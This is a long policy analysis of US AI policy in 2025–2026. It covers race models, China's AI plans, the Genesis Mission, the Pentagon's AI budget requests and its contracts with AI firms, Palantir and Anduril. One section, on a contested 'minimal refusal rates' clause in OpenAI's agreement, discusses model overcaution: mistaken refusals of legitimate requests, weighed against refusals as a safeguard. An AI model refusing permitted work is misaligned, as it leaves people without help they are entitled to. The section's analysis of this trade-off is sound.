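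Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the possible disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster makes deployment a worse bet without making anyone less likely to deploy. He expects smaller accidents to deter nobody, because the prize would still be there. He suggests making developers liable for the damage and making the winner share the prize. Sharing is the more credible proposal, since no court would be left to collect damages after an extinction, although Tan believes the prospect of liability could still deter developers beforehand.

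The cancellation is correct, but it requires the strong assumption that the rival will deploy anyway and that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. In the invented example, this is the case where the rival is already racing and the risk is 20 percent whatever the other country does. If waiting lowers the risk, by leaving time for tests or persuading the rival to wait too, dD no longer cancels. Tan gives much the same explanation for his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, who study countries that are still deciding whether to race. If both are right, agreements are much easier to reach before a race than during one.

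A third group tried to map the cases in between. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two countries a choice between pausing, which they treat as completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They vary the size of the leader's lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four situations result:

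- If the countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If they fear it less and are closely matched, both race.
- In some conditions each will pause only if it trusts the other to.
- In others the leader pauses because it is ahead and has a lot to lose, while the country behind takes its chance to overtake.

The last case is the most troubling for anyone who wants the United States to set an example. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would work. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the danger they perceive, and cite polls and scientists' statements as evidence that this perception is growing. The polls are mostly American, however, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure themselves,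 based on surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

These models show which beliefs would have to be true for racing to be the right choice, but a president could not decide whether to race from the models alone. Only a few of these beliefs can be tested against evidence now, including whether China is already racing.

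### What China is after

In August 2025 the Chinese government issued a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through the economy. Its targets for the use of AI devices, agents and applications are 70 percent by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 and universal use by 2035, according to *China's next five-year bet* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS reads the targets as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, noted in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the plan doesn't present AGI as the source of the growth it promises and says relatively little about frontier models.

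Later measures follow the same pattern. Xu (2026) reported in *China seeks 'safe and reliable' AI supply* that eight Chinese government agencies published a plan in January 2026 to put three to five large models to work in manufacturing and to secure a "safe and reliable" supply of core AI technology by 2027. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes rapid progress with robots, driverless taxis and delivery drones, and places China well ahead in such physical uses of AI.

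Some evidence points the other way. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Xi gave equal weight to research breakthroughs and wide use, and Jamestown argues that Beijing sees the two as supporting each other. Some companies are more explicit. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

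In March 2026 the Chinese government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. It was the first important national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, as an online forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, notes. The plan also uses the ambiguous Chinese term for "general AI". A government that had decided to stake its country's future on AGI could have kept quiet about it, but it would be odd to announce the decision in passing.

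The public record therefore suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants AI in its factories, services and armed forces, but also supports frontier research in case it matters. Sheehan accepts that the emphasis on applications could be a smokescreen, as the China analyst Julian Gewirtz has suggested. But a secret effort big enough to compete would need very many advanced chips, which American export controls have made scarce in China, and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for it. The longer nobody reports such an effort, the less likely it is to exist, although a smaller programme could easily escape notice.

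Beijing could change its mind, especially if Washington announced a race or if American models suddenly gave the United States a military advantage, so Chinese chip purchases and data centres are worth watching closely. For now, the premise that China is racing to superintelligence rests more on what some Chinese companies say than on what their government has ordered. If the main contest is over who puts AI to use faster, the United States would lose it by spending heavily on a crash programme to build superintelligence.

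## 2025 and 2026: the federal programmes launched under the comparison

Trump administration officials repeatedly compared AI with the Manhattan Project in 2025, but they did not publicly start a crash programme to build AGI. They removed rules, set up a science programme, and in 2026 asked Congress for about $100 billion for military computing and drones. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a new fiscal year budget for any of it.

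### Wright's "second Manhattan project"

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It did not define dominance, so nobody can say when the country has achieved it. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July. Agencies had to find anything done under Biden's revoked 2023 order that stood in the way of the new policy, then suspend, revise or rescind it. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

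The order created no laboratory and provided no money. Trump credited free markets and entrepreneurs for America's lead and treated government rules as the main obstacle to keeping it. He was promising to interfere less with an existing industry, whereas General Groves had needed to build a new one.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department grew out of the Manhattan Project and still owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, added the comparison a month later. Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* reports that he called AI "the next Manhattan Project" outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, three weeks into the job. At Oak Ridge on 28 February he said, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes the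 event there as a one-day session in which more than 1,000 government scientists tried out commercial AI models.

In July Wright posted that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project". The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* noted that on the same day Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy. By then Wright had applied the phrase both to a day of software trials and to the whole contest over AI. His most specific point was that the country had to produce abundant electricity before it could win. That part of the comparison is sound, since Groves put his uranium plants at Oak Ridge partly because the region had plenty of power.

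### What the Genesis order set up

Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), issued the same day, refers to the Apollo programme instead, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned both.

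The order is about using AI for science, and AGI does not appear in it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This goal is almost as hard to test as AGI, because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

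The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, government datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run the experiments. A project on extracting rare-earth metals illustrates how these parts could work together. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, language models trained on chemistry will propose molecules that bind to particular rare-earth ions and release them when switched electrically. Researchers will then test the proposals with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements, and the results are meant to improve the next round of proposals.

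Trump set a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges;
- 90 days to identify computing resources;
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models;
- 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities;
- 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.

The Energy Department published 26 challenges in February 2026 and had 33 by July. It demonstrated the Genesis Mission platform on 22 July, a month early. The demonstration was a recorded video, which slightly disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Staff from several laboratories had built parts of the platform, but a recording is weak evidence that outsiders could use it.

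The government is to contribute its 17 national laboratories, with roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, while companies contribute computing and models. In the video, a researcher picks a model, generates an access key and starts work without waiting for a purchase. The order requires Wright to write standard agreements with outside partners, settle who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, and vet the people who use the system. It does not give him a DX rating or any authority over what AI companies build.

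Some of the work is military. The department wants AI to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, and one of the challenges added in July is to speed up the design of weapons components. Military policy also affected which companies took part. Anthropic was among the first collaborators, but FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* reported that by March 2026 the Genesis website no longer listed it, following its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic returned as a donor in October.

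### Appropriations, redirected funds and pledges

Trump announced no budget for Genesis, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* pointed out, and he launched it while agencies were cutting research grants. The order states seven times, in varying words, that work depends on available appropriations.

The Energy Department therefore began with money it already had. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for a science cloud, a group developing AI models and related projects. In March 2026 it invited research teams to compete for $293 million. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, said the department was using fiscal 2026 funds to launch much of the work, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Congress had appropriated these funds for the department's research in general.

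On 22 July the department announced the first 278 winning projects, and the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis. The projects drew on the $293 million, as MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports, and the department had allocated about $250 million of it, or about $900,000 per project. News reports soon conflated the two announcements. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, described the $5 billion as funding the 278 projects, which would mean about $18 million each. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4.

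More than 15 agencies committed the $5 billion in total. It includes research awards, future funding competitions, datasets and access to research facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of this is uncertain. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), but Congress had not yet appropriated money for fiscal 2027. Other parts are probably work that agencies would have paid for anyway and now count towards Genesis.

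On 8 October, eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* explains that the companies promised software tools and computing credits, not cash, and that the White House did not say how it had valued them or when the companies would deliver them. Nvidia is spreading its $1 billion over five years, and some of it will go to universities and cloud providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Commits $1B To US Science*.

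Scientists often lack computing time, so credits can be as useful to them as cash. But the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and they accustom scientists to the donors' products. A government that relies on them also has little control over how long the supply lasts.

| Announcement | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Science cloud and AI models, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly existing research funds |
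| First competition, 278 projects, July 2026 | $293 million available | Existing research funds |
| Commitments by more than 15 agencies, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | A mixture of awards, plans, data and facilities; part of it depends on future appropriations |
| Twelve larger projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Energy Department research funds |
| Pledges by 11 companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Credits and tools |
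| Request for a new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | New appropriation, which both chambers rejected |

The $1.2 billion in the last row was the main request for new money, and it would have paid for several AI supercomputers. But the White House also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 13 percent, or about $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. The cut would have nearly offset the new money, with much of the AI office's funding coming at the expense of physics and chemistry research.

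Lawmakers from both parties have praised Genesis, but they have not given it the money the White House wanted. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. The share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak would today be more than 250 times that amount. In late November the department was still funded at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told FedScoop that he had no bigger priority than Congress.

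### The Pentagon's $100 billion request

The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (April 2026) proposed $1.5 trillion for defence, 42 percent more than the year before. MeriTalk reported that $350 billion of this would come from a separate reconciliation bill, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production.

The Pentagon calls its AI infrastructure plan the AI Arsenal. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the department would build hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers. These would replace the scattered clusters of chips the department has been funding. DefenseScoop puts the fiscal 2027 cost at $29.5 billion. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s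 FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026) gives a higher figure of $46 billion, which appears to cover several years because it is described as a multi-year investment.

The headquarters in the earlier example could run its target-ranking tool on these machines instead of renting space in a contractor's secure cloud. In a war, the military would not have to compete with other customers for computing time, and no cloud company could cut it off. The company that built the model would still own it, because owning a data centre does not give the Pentagon the rights to the software running there. Owning AI chips is also a financial risk, because they lose much of their value within a few years and the government has to replace them, while a cloud company can pass its older chips on to less demanding customers.

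The drone request is more than 50 times the roughly $1 billion that Replicator received over two years. Large, reliable orders would give manufacturers a reason to expand, which would ease one of Replicator's problems. More production would not fix its other problems, unreliable drones and missing coordination software. It could leave the forces with many drones that do not work together.

### Why officials chose reconciliation

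Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can block them with a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Republicans had used one in 2025 to give defence about $150 billion, and the administration wanted to do it again. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave a different reason for using reconciliation. He said the money was for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon also argued that reconciliation made large, one-time investments easier.

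This explanation works fairly well for a data centre, which the government builds once, but less well for the chips and electricity. It works badly for drones that the military expects to lose and replace, because a factory that expands for a single order may have nothing to make two years later.

Appropriators on the Republican-led committees in both chambers objected on similar grounds. In June the House committee approved a $1.07 trillion defence bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty*. In its report, the committee called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve 1T defense bill, adopt War Department renaming* (2026). The committee considered only the regular part of the request. Its bill included $1 billion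 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator's work, and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*. House Democrats proposed applying the committee's usual spending conditions to reconciliation money.

Senators made the more damaging criticism in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's money, which was slower than usual. Stopgap laws also do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, so these can run out of money while others continue. The administration had argued that reconciliation offered speed and flexibility, but it worked better for getting money from Congress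 than for spending it.

The senators' own bill moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, mostly for munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the bill provided a total of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including another $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. This was far less than the $53.6 billion requested, although the two figures do not cover quite the same things. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no similar transfer for the AI data centres, so they seem to depend on reconciliation.

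Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be a third reconciliation bill", Defense Daily reported. In November the $350 billion package was still only a proposal. The separate defence authorisation bill can set policy for AI and drones but cannot fund them.

### How closely the programmes resemble the original

The AI Arsenal most resembles the Manhattan Project in who would control it. The government would own the buildings and machines, as it did in the 1940s, and would use them for classified work. But the plan is much less secret, since its cost and general purpose are in public budget documents. It also lacks a single aim. However urgent, it is a large procurement of general-purpose computing equipment, which the military would use for whatever it needed, including a great deal of commercial AI.

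The drone programme is also procurement. Its nearest wartime equivalent is aircraft production, which reached about 96,000 planes in 1944. The main difficulty then was building large numbers of machines that engineers already understood, and keeping production going while designs changed. Aircraft production would be a more useful historical model for the drone programme than the bomb, because it draws attention to factories, repeat orders and reliability.

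Genesis is a science programme. It has inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and some of its nuclear weapons work, but universities lead most of the projects, the Department of Energy publishes a list of them, and private companies own the most capable models. Its director asks Congress for money in public, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, got most of his funding without telling Congress what it was for.

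Supporters can reply that it is too early to judge, since Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" and the bomb programme also started small. But the large sums for the bomb followed a finding that a particular weapon was feasible. Genesis has dozens of separate challenges, and success in one, such as a better way to extract rare earths, would not justify spending a hundred times more on the rest.

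A later government could still use Genesis for a more secretive purpose, such as building AGI itself. It would already have shared access to supercomputers and government data, procedures for vetting users, and working agreements with the leading AI companies, but it would need far more computing power. In a single year, the national project that Epoch AI modelled would cost more than five times what the Pentagon has requested for the AI Arsenal over several years.

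## 2025 and 2026: what the contracts buy and how contractors shape adoption

The Pentagon turned to commercial AI models before it asked Congress for the AI Arsenal to run them on. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to adapt their models for military work, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) called its approach "commercial-first". It wanted the armed forces to gain experience with frontier AI and the companies to better understand what the armed forces need. That understanding can help a company build better products and influence what the military asks for next.

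### How much the Pentagon committed

Most reports led with the $200 million ceiling on each contract, but the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives that figure for OpenAI's agreement, which came a month before the others. Anthropic's record on HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows the same amount, as do the notices in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) and EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). AIQ Phase is apparently the company through which xAI signed. The four ceilings total $800 million, and the four commitments total just under $8 million, or 1 percent of that.

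Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that OpenAI was due to finish by July 2026, whereas the headline sums of large technology contracts usually stretch over many years. Public records do not show the money arriving that quickly. As of the end of March 2026, HigherGov showed that the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its commitment by one dollar. According to HigherGov, Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. It committed the full $3.5 million at once, so this smaller agreement guaranteed OpenAI more money than the $200 million one.

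The Pentagon may have made payments for classified work that the database does not capture. But even the full $200 million would have been only 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI claimed at the time. The agreement was worth more to OpenAI as a way into a very large market, and the company launched its government business the day the agreement was announced.

### What the companies agreed to do

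The agreements stayed out of public view for more than a year. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept is a critic of military AI and disclosed that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

The four companies were to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI would work on agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. The ranking tool in the earlier example only sorts reports that someone gives it, while an agent could search for the reports itself, request a missing satellite image and draft the summary for the officer.

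Much of the rest concerns advice and information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on those plans, explain what their models can do and predict what the next ones will do. Their engineers and policy specialists join officials in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use.

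The companies must also forecast risks, including the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks their forecasts so far have had little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. The companies know their models better than anyone else, so it makes sense to ask them. Her objection is strongest if nobody independent checks the answers, and there is some reason to fear that. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, reviewed its own AI projects and found the department "dependent on vendors to self-monitor", according to *The Business of Military AI*, a critical study for the Brennan Center for Justice (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

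The government redacted a good deal of the contracts before releasing them. It blacked out the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. It also removed all the text of a section headed "System Oversight" from a 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but this is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the outlet was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

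Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, argued in the same article that the companies' promises about autonomous weapons mean less than they appear to, since the contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas of work. The contradiction is less direct than she suggests, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck. But in practice, it can be hard to separate weapons from other autonomous systems. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology to direct drone swarms. According to Toh and Ayoub, one successful entrant, the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. An OpenAI official had told Breaking Defense in June 2025 that the company's ban on weapons applied to its Pentagon work. As with OpenAI's earlier project with Anduril, the question is whether the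 voice interface counts as part of a weapon.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Companies train commercial language models to refuse some questions, such as how to make a bomb. An engineer who clears minefields may have a good reason to ask a similar question, so a military customer will want fewer refusals than a school would.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003, included a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that label. OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. It says the Pentagon proposed the wording in an earlier draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts,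 and none of the files it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

The public cannot tell from this what the final contract requires. On either account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, and contract terms cannot easily replace the model's refusals as a safeguard. Contract terms work only if someone notices a breach, and a supplier may see very little of what happens on a classified network. A refusal takes effect immediately, even if nobody from the company is watching. Refusals are also imprecise, because the model cannot check who is asking or why. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not separate mistaken refusals from necessary ones. A careful contract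 could demand fewer mistaken refusals while keeping a short list of requests the model must always refuse.

### Palantir, Anduril and GenAI.mil

Palantir and Anduril have much larger agreements than the AI laboratories. In 2025 the Army combined 75 of its contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement covers Titan, which turns data on troops, tanks and artillery into intelligence for soldiers. It also covers licences for the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven. Commanders now use it to combine data and choose targets.

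Anduril, founded in 2017, began with surveillance towers on the Mexican border. Its software, Lattice, links sensors and vehicles so that an operator can control them together. In 2024 Anduril won work on Replicator and on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2025 it took over the Army's augmented-reality headset from Microsoft, which had not produced a version that worked well enough. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril its own umbrella agreement, worth up to $20 billion.

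| Agreement or programme | Ceiling or plan | Money committed or spent |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes by four AI companies | $200 million each | About $2 million each at signing |
| Cyber Command agreement with OpenAI | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Palantir's Army agreement | $10 billion over ten years | Depends on the Army's orders |
| Maven Smart System | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | A spending plan |
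| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, all suppliers | $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029 | A spending plan |
| Army headset, under Microsoft | $22 billion | About $1.5 billion by 2023 |
| Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | $9 billion | About $1 billion by early 2026 |

Annual revenue is a better measure of the two companies' size than these ceilings. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir earned $903 million from defence in fiscal 2025 and Anduril $912 million, while Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, earned $76 billion. The newer companies are growing much faster, with Anduril's defence revenue more than doubling in a typical year. Investors expect much more growth and valued Palantir at $324 billion in February 2026, more than four of the five largest traditional contractors. Both companies therefore have a strong interest in the military adopting AI quickly.

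GenAI.mil reaches far more people than any of these systems, but its cost is hard to determine. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), and Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that, in May 2026, the Pentagon said staff were using the platform to cut many tasks "from months to days". That would be an extraordinary gain. By comparison, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT saved state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot about 105 minutes a day on routine work. Timing specific tasks before and after staff adopted the platform, and counting the errors, would test the Pentagon's claim.

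### Advice on strategy and requirements

A company can influence a purchase long before there is a contract to compete for. Suppose a laboratory tells the Pentagon that its next model will read a million pages at once. Officials include this ability in their plans, and a year later the headquarters in the Pacific requires it for its ranking tool. Perhaps only two companies can meet the requirement. An older program that reads 500 reports a day no longer qualifies, even though the headquarters receives only 500 a day. Nobody has behaved improperly, and the officials may even be right to plan ahead.

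The 2025 agreements deliberately create this opening. Google's agreement requires it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", and all four companies are supposed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adoption. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes another, a working group in which laboratories and cloud providers will meet the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expects the group to be an important forum on new capabilities and privacy.

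Federal rules for ordinary contracts have long restricted companies from writing specifications and then competing to meet them, with exceptions for companies that develop the technology. Other transaction agreements are exempt from most such rules, though the parties can write their own. The contracts require the companies to give advice, but they do not show that the advice changed any requirement.

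The evidence of influence on legislation is clearer. According to Toh and Ayoub, Congress in 2021 wrote into law more than 100 recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included several technology executives. Congress had asked for the commission's advice, and members of both parties voted for the resulting laws.

### Engineers placed with the users

Under the February 2026 amendment, OpenAI is to place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which direct operations in each part of the world.

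An engineer at the Pacific headquarters would find out within days why officers distrust the ranking tool. If it ranks old sightings above new ones, for example, the engineer could fix it in an afternoon. Without the engineer, the complaint might take months to get through a programme office. Project Maven's first director learned in 2017 that software trained in one place needs adjusting in another, which is a good reason to keep the people who can adjust it close by.

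The engineer will also hear what the officers want next and can suggest something the company sells. Rivals learn of the need only when the government publishes it, and by then the officers may have spent weeks with a working demonstration. Over time the unit may also stop training its own people to understand the system. The amendment permits these placements, but neither side has said publicly how many engineers have gone, where they work, or whether they may help plan new purchases.

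### Data, interfaces and the cost of leaving

Suppose the headquarters wants to replace the supplier of its ranking tool. Replacing the model may be the easiest step. Over two years, staff have connected dozens of data sources, configured the software to treat "vehicle" in one database and "veh" in another as the same thing, set rules for who may see what, trained several hundred officers, and obtained a security authorization for the whole system. A new supplier would have to repeat nearly all of this while the old system kept running. A rival's offer must therefore be better by more than the cost of switching, and the current supplier can raise its price by almost that much before it loses the customer.

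Palantir is the clearest case because its products occupy this middle layer. Foundry combines a customer's data, and Gotham uses the combined data to help choose targets and forces. All the armed services have bought Palantir's software. The company can also earn money from other companies' success, since the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on it for key components. Anthropic's model, Claude, reached classified users largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

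Pentagon officials know about the problem, and in August 2025 they issued guidance on securing the rights they need to use, repair and upgrade AI systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). But other transaction agreements, which the department now prefers for software, let suppliers keep more of those rights. When the Pentagon signed its classified-network deals in May 2026, after its break with Anthropic, it said having several suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

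With three companies' models available on the same network, officials should be able to replace one without rebuilding everything around it. Replacing the infrastructure would be harder, because the models still run on a few companies' clouds and reach many users through Palantir. The deals with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI could do more to reduce dependence on suppliers, since both companies make open models that the government can inspect, modify and run on its own machines. However, Reflection had not yet released one when it signed.

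Mixing suppliers also creates problems. During a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies were running Anduril's Lattice software, and the Navy had so much trouble coordinating them that it halted operations for safety reasons. Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch. Such failures make buying everything from one company more attractive to the officers who experience them.

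Dependence on a supplier becomes more expensive when the buyer cannot see the supplier's costs. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, companies must certify their cost data on large contracts that lack real price competition. By 2025 Congress had raised the threshold to $10 million and exempted companies that do little traditional defence work. The Pentagon has also bought Maven Smart System licences as a commercial product, which avoids the requirement. Toh and Ayoub object that a system for classified targeting has few commercial equivalents to compare prices with. Relaxing these rules makes sense for a company's first contract, because they discourage newcomers, but less sense for its tenth, when the Pentagon can no longer easily switch suppliers.

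### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying, about twice what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about three times its 2020 figure. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, formerly Raytheon, $10.6 million. The newcomers spent far more relative to their defence revenue, with Palantir spending nearly $5 for every $1,000 and Anduril almost $2, compared with about 15 cents for Lockheed and 30 cents for RTX. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a lobbying office costs much the same whatever a company's sales, and Palantir also has a large civilian business to lobby for.

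Anduril also seems to be copying traditional contractors, which spread their factories over many congressional districts so that cancelling a weapon would eliminate jobs in all of them. Anduril, a Californian company, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island. It needs factories somewhere, so the locations alone are weak evidence of this strategy.

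In August 2025 a group of investors and companies created Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes those "looking to slow down AI deployment". Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale. Andreessen and Lonsdale were both early investors in Anduril, and Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir. The super PAC mainly targets civilian regulation of AI, and nobody has tied its spending to a military contract. It could still affect military policy, because members of Congress who fear its spending may be reluctant to demand stricter testing of any AI.

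### Staff who move between companies and government

Michael Obadal was a senior director at Anduril until Trump chose him as under secretary of the Army, a post that oversees the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy. The Senate confirmed him in September 2025, and six months later the Army signed its $20 billion agreement with Anduril. Obadal had promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. If he kept that promise, he had no part in the agreement, and Anduril had been winning large contracts for years before he took office. But a recusal covers particular decisions, and does not stop an official from favouring the kind of product his old company makes, which he may sincerely consider the best.

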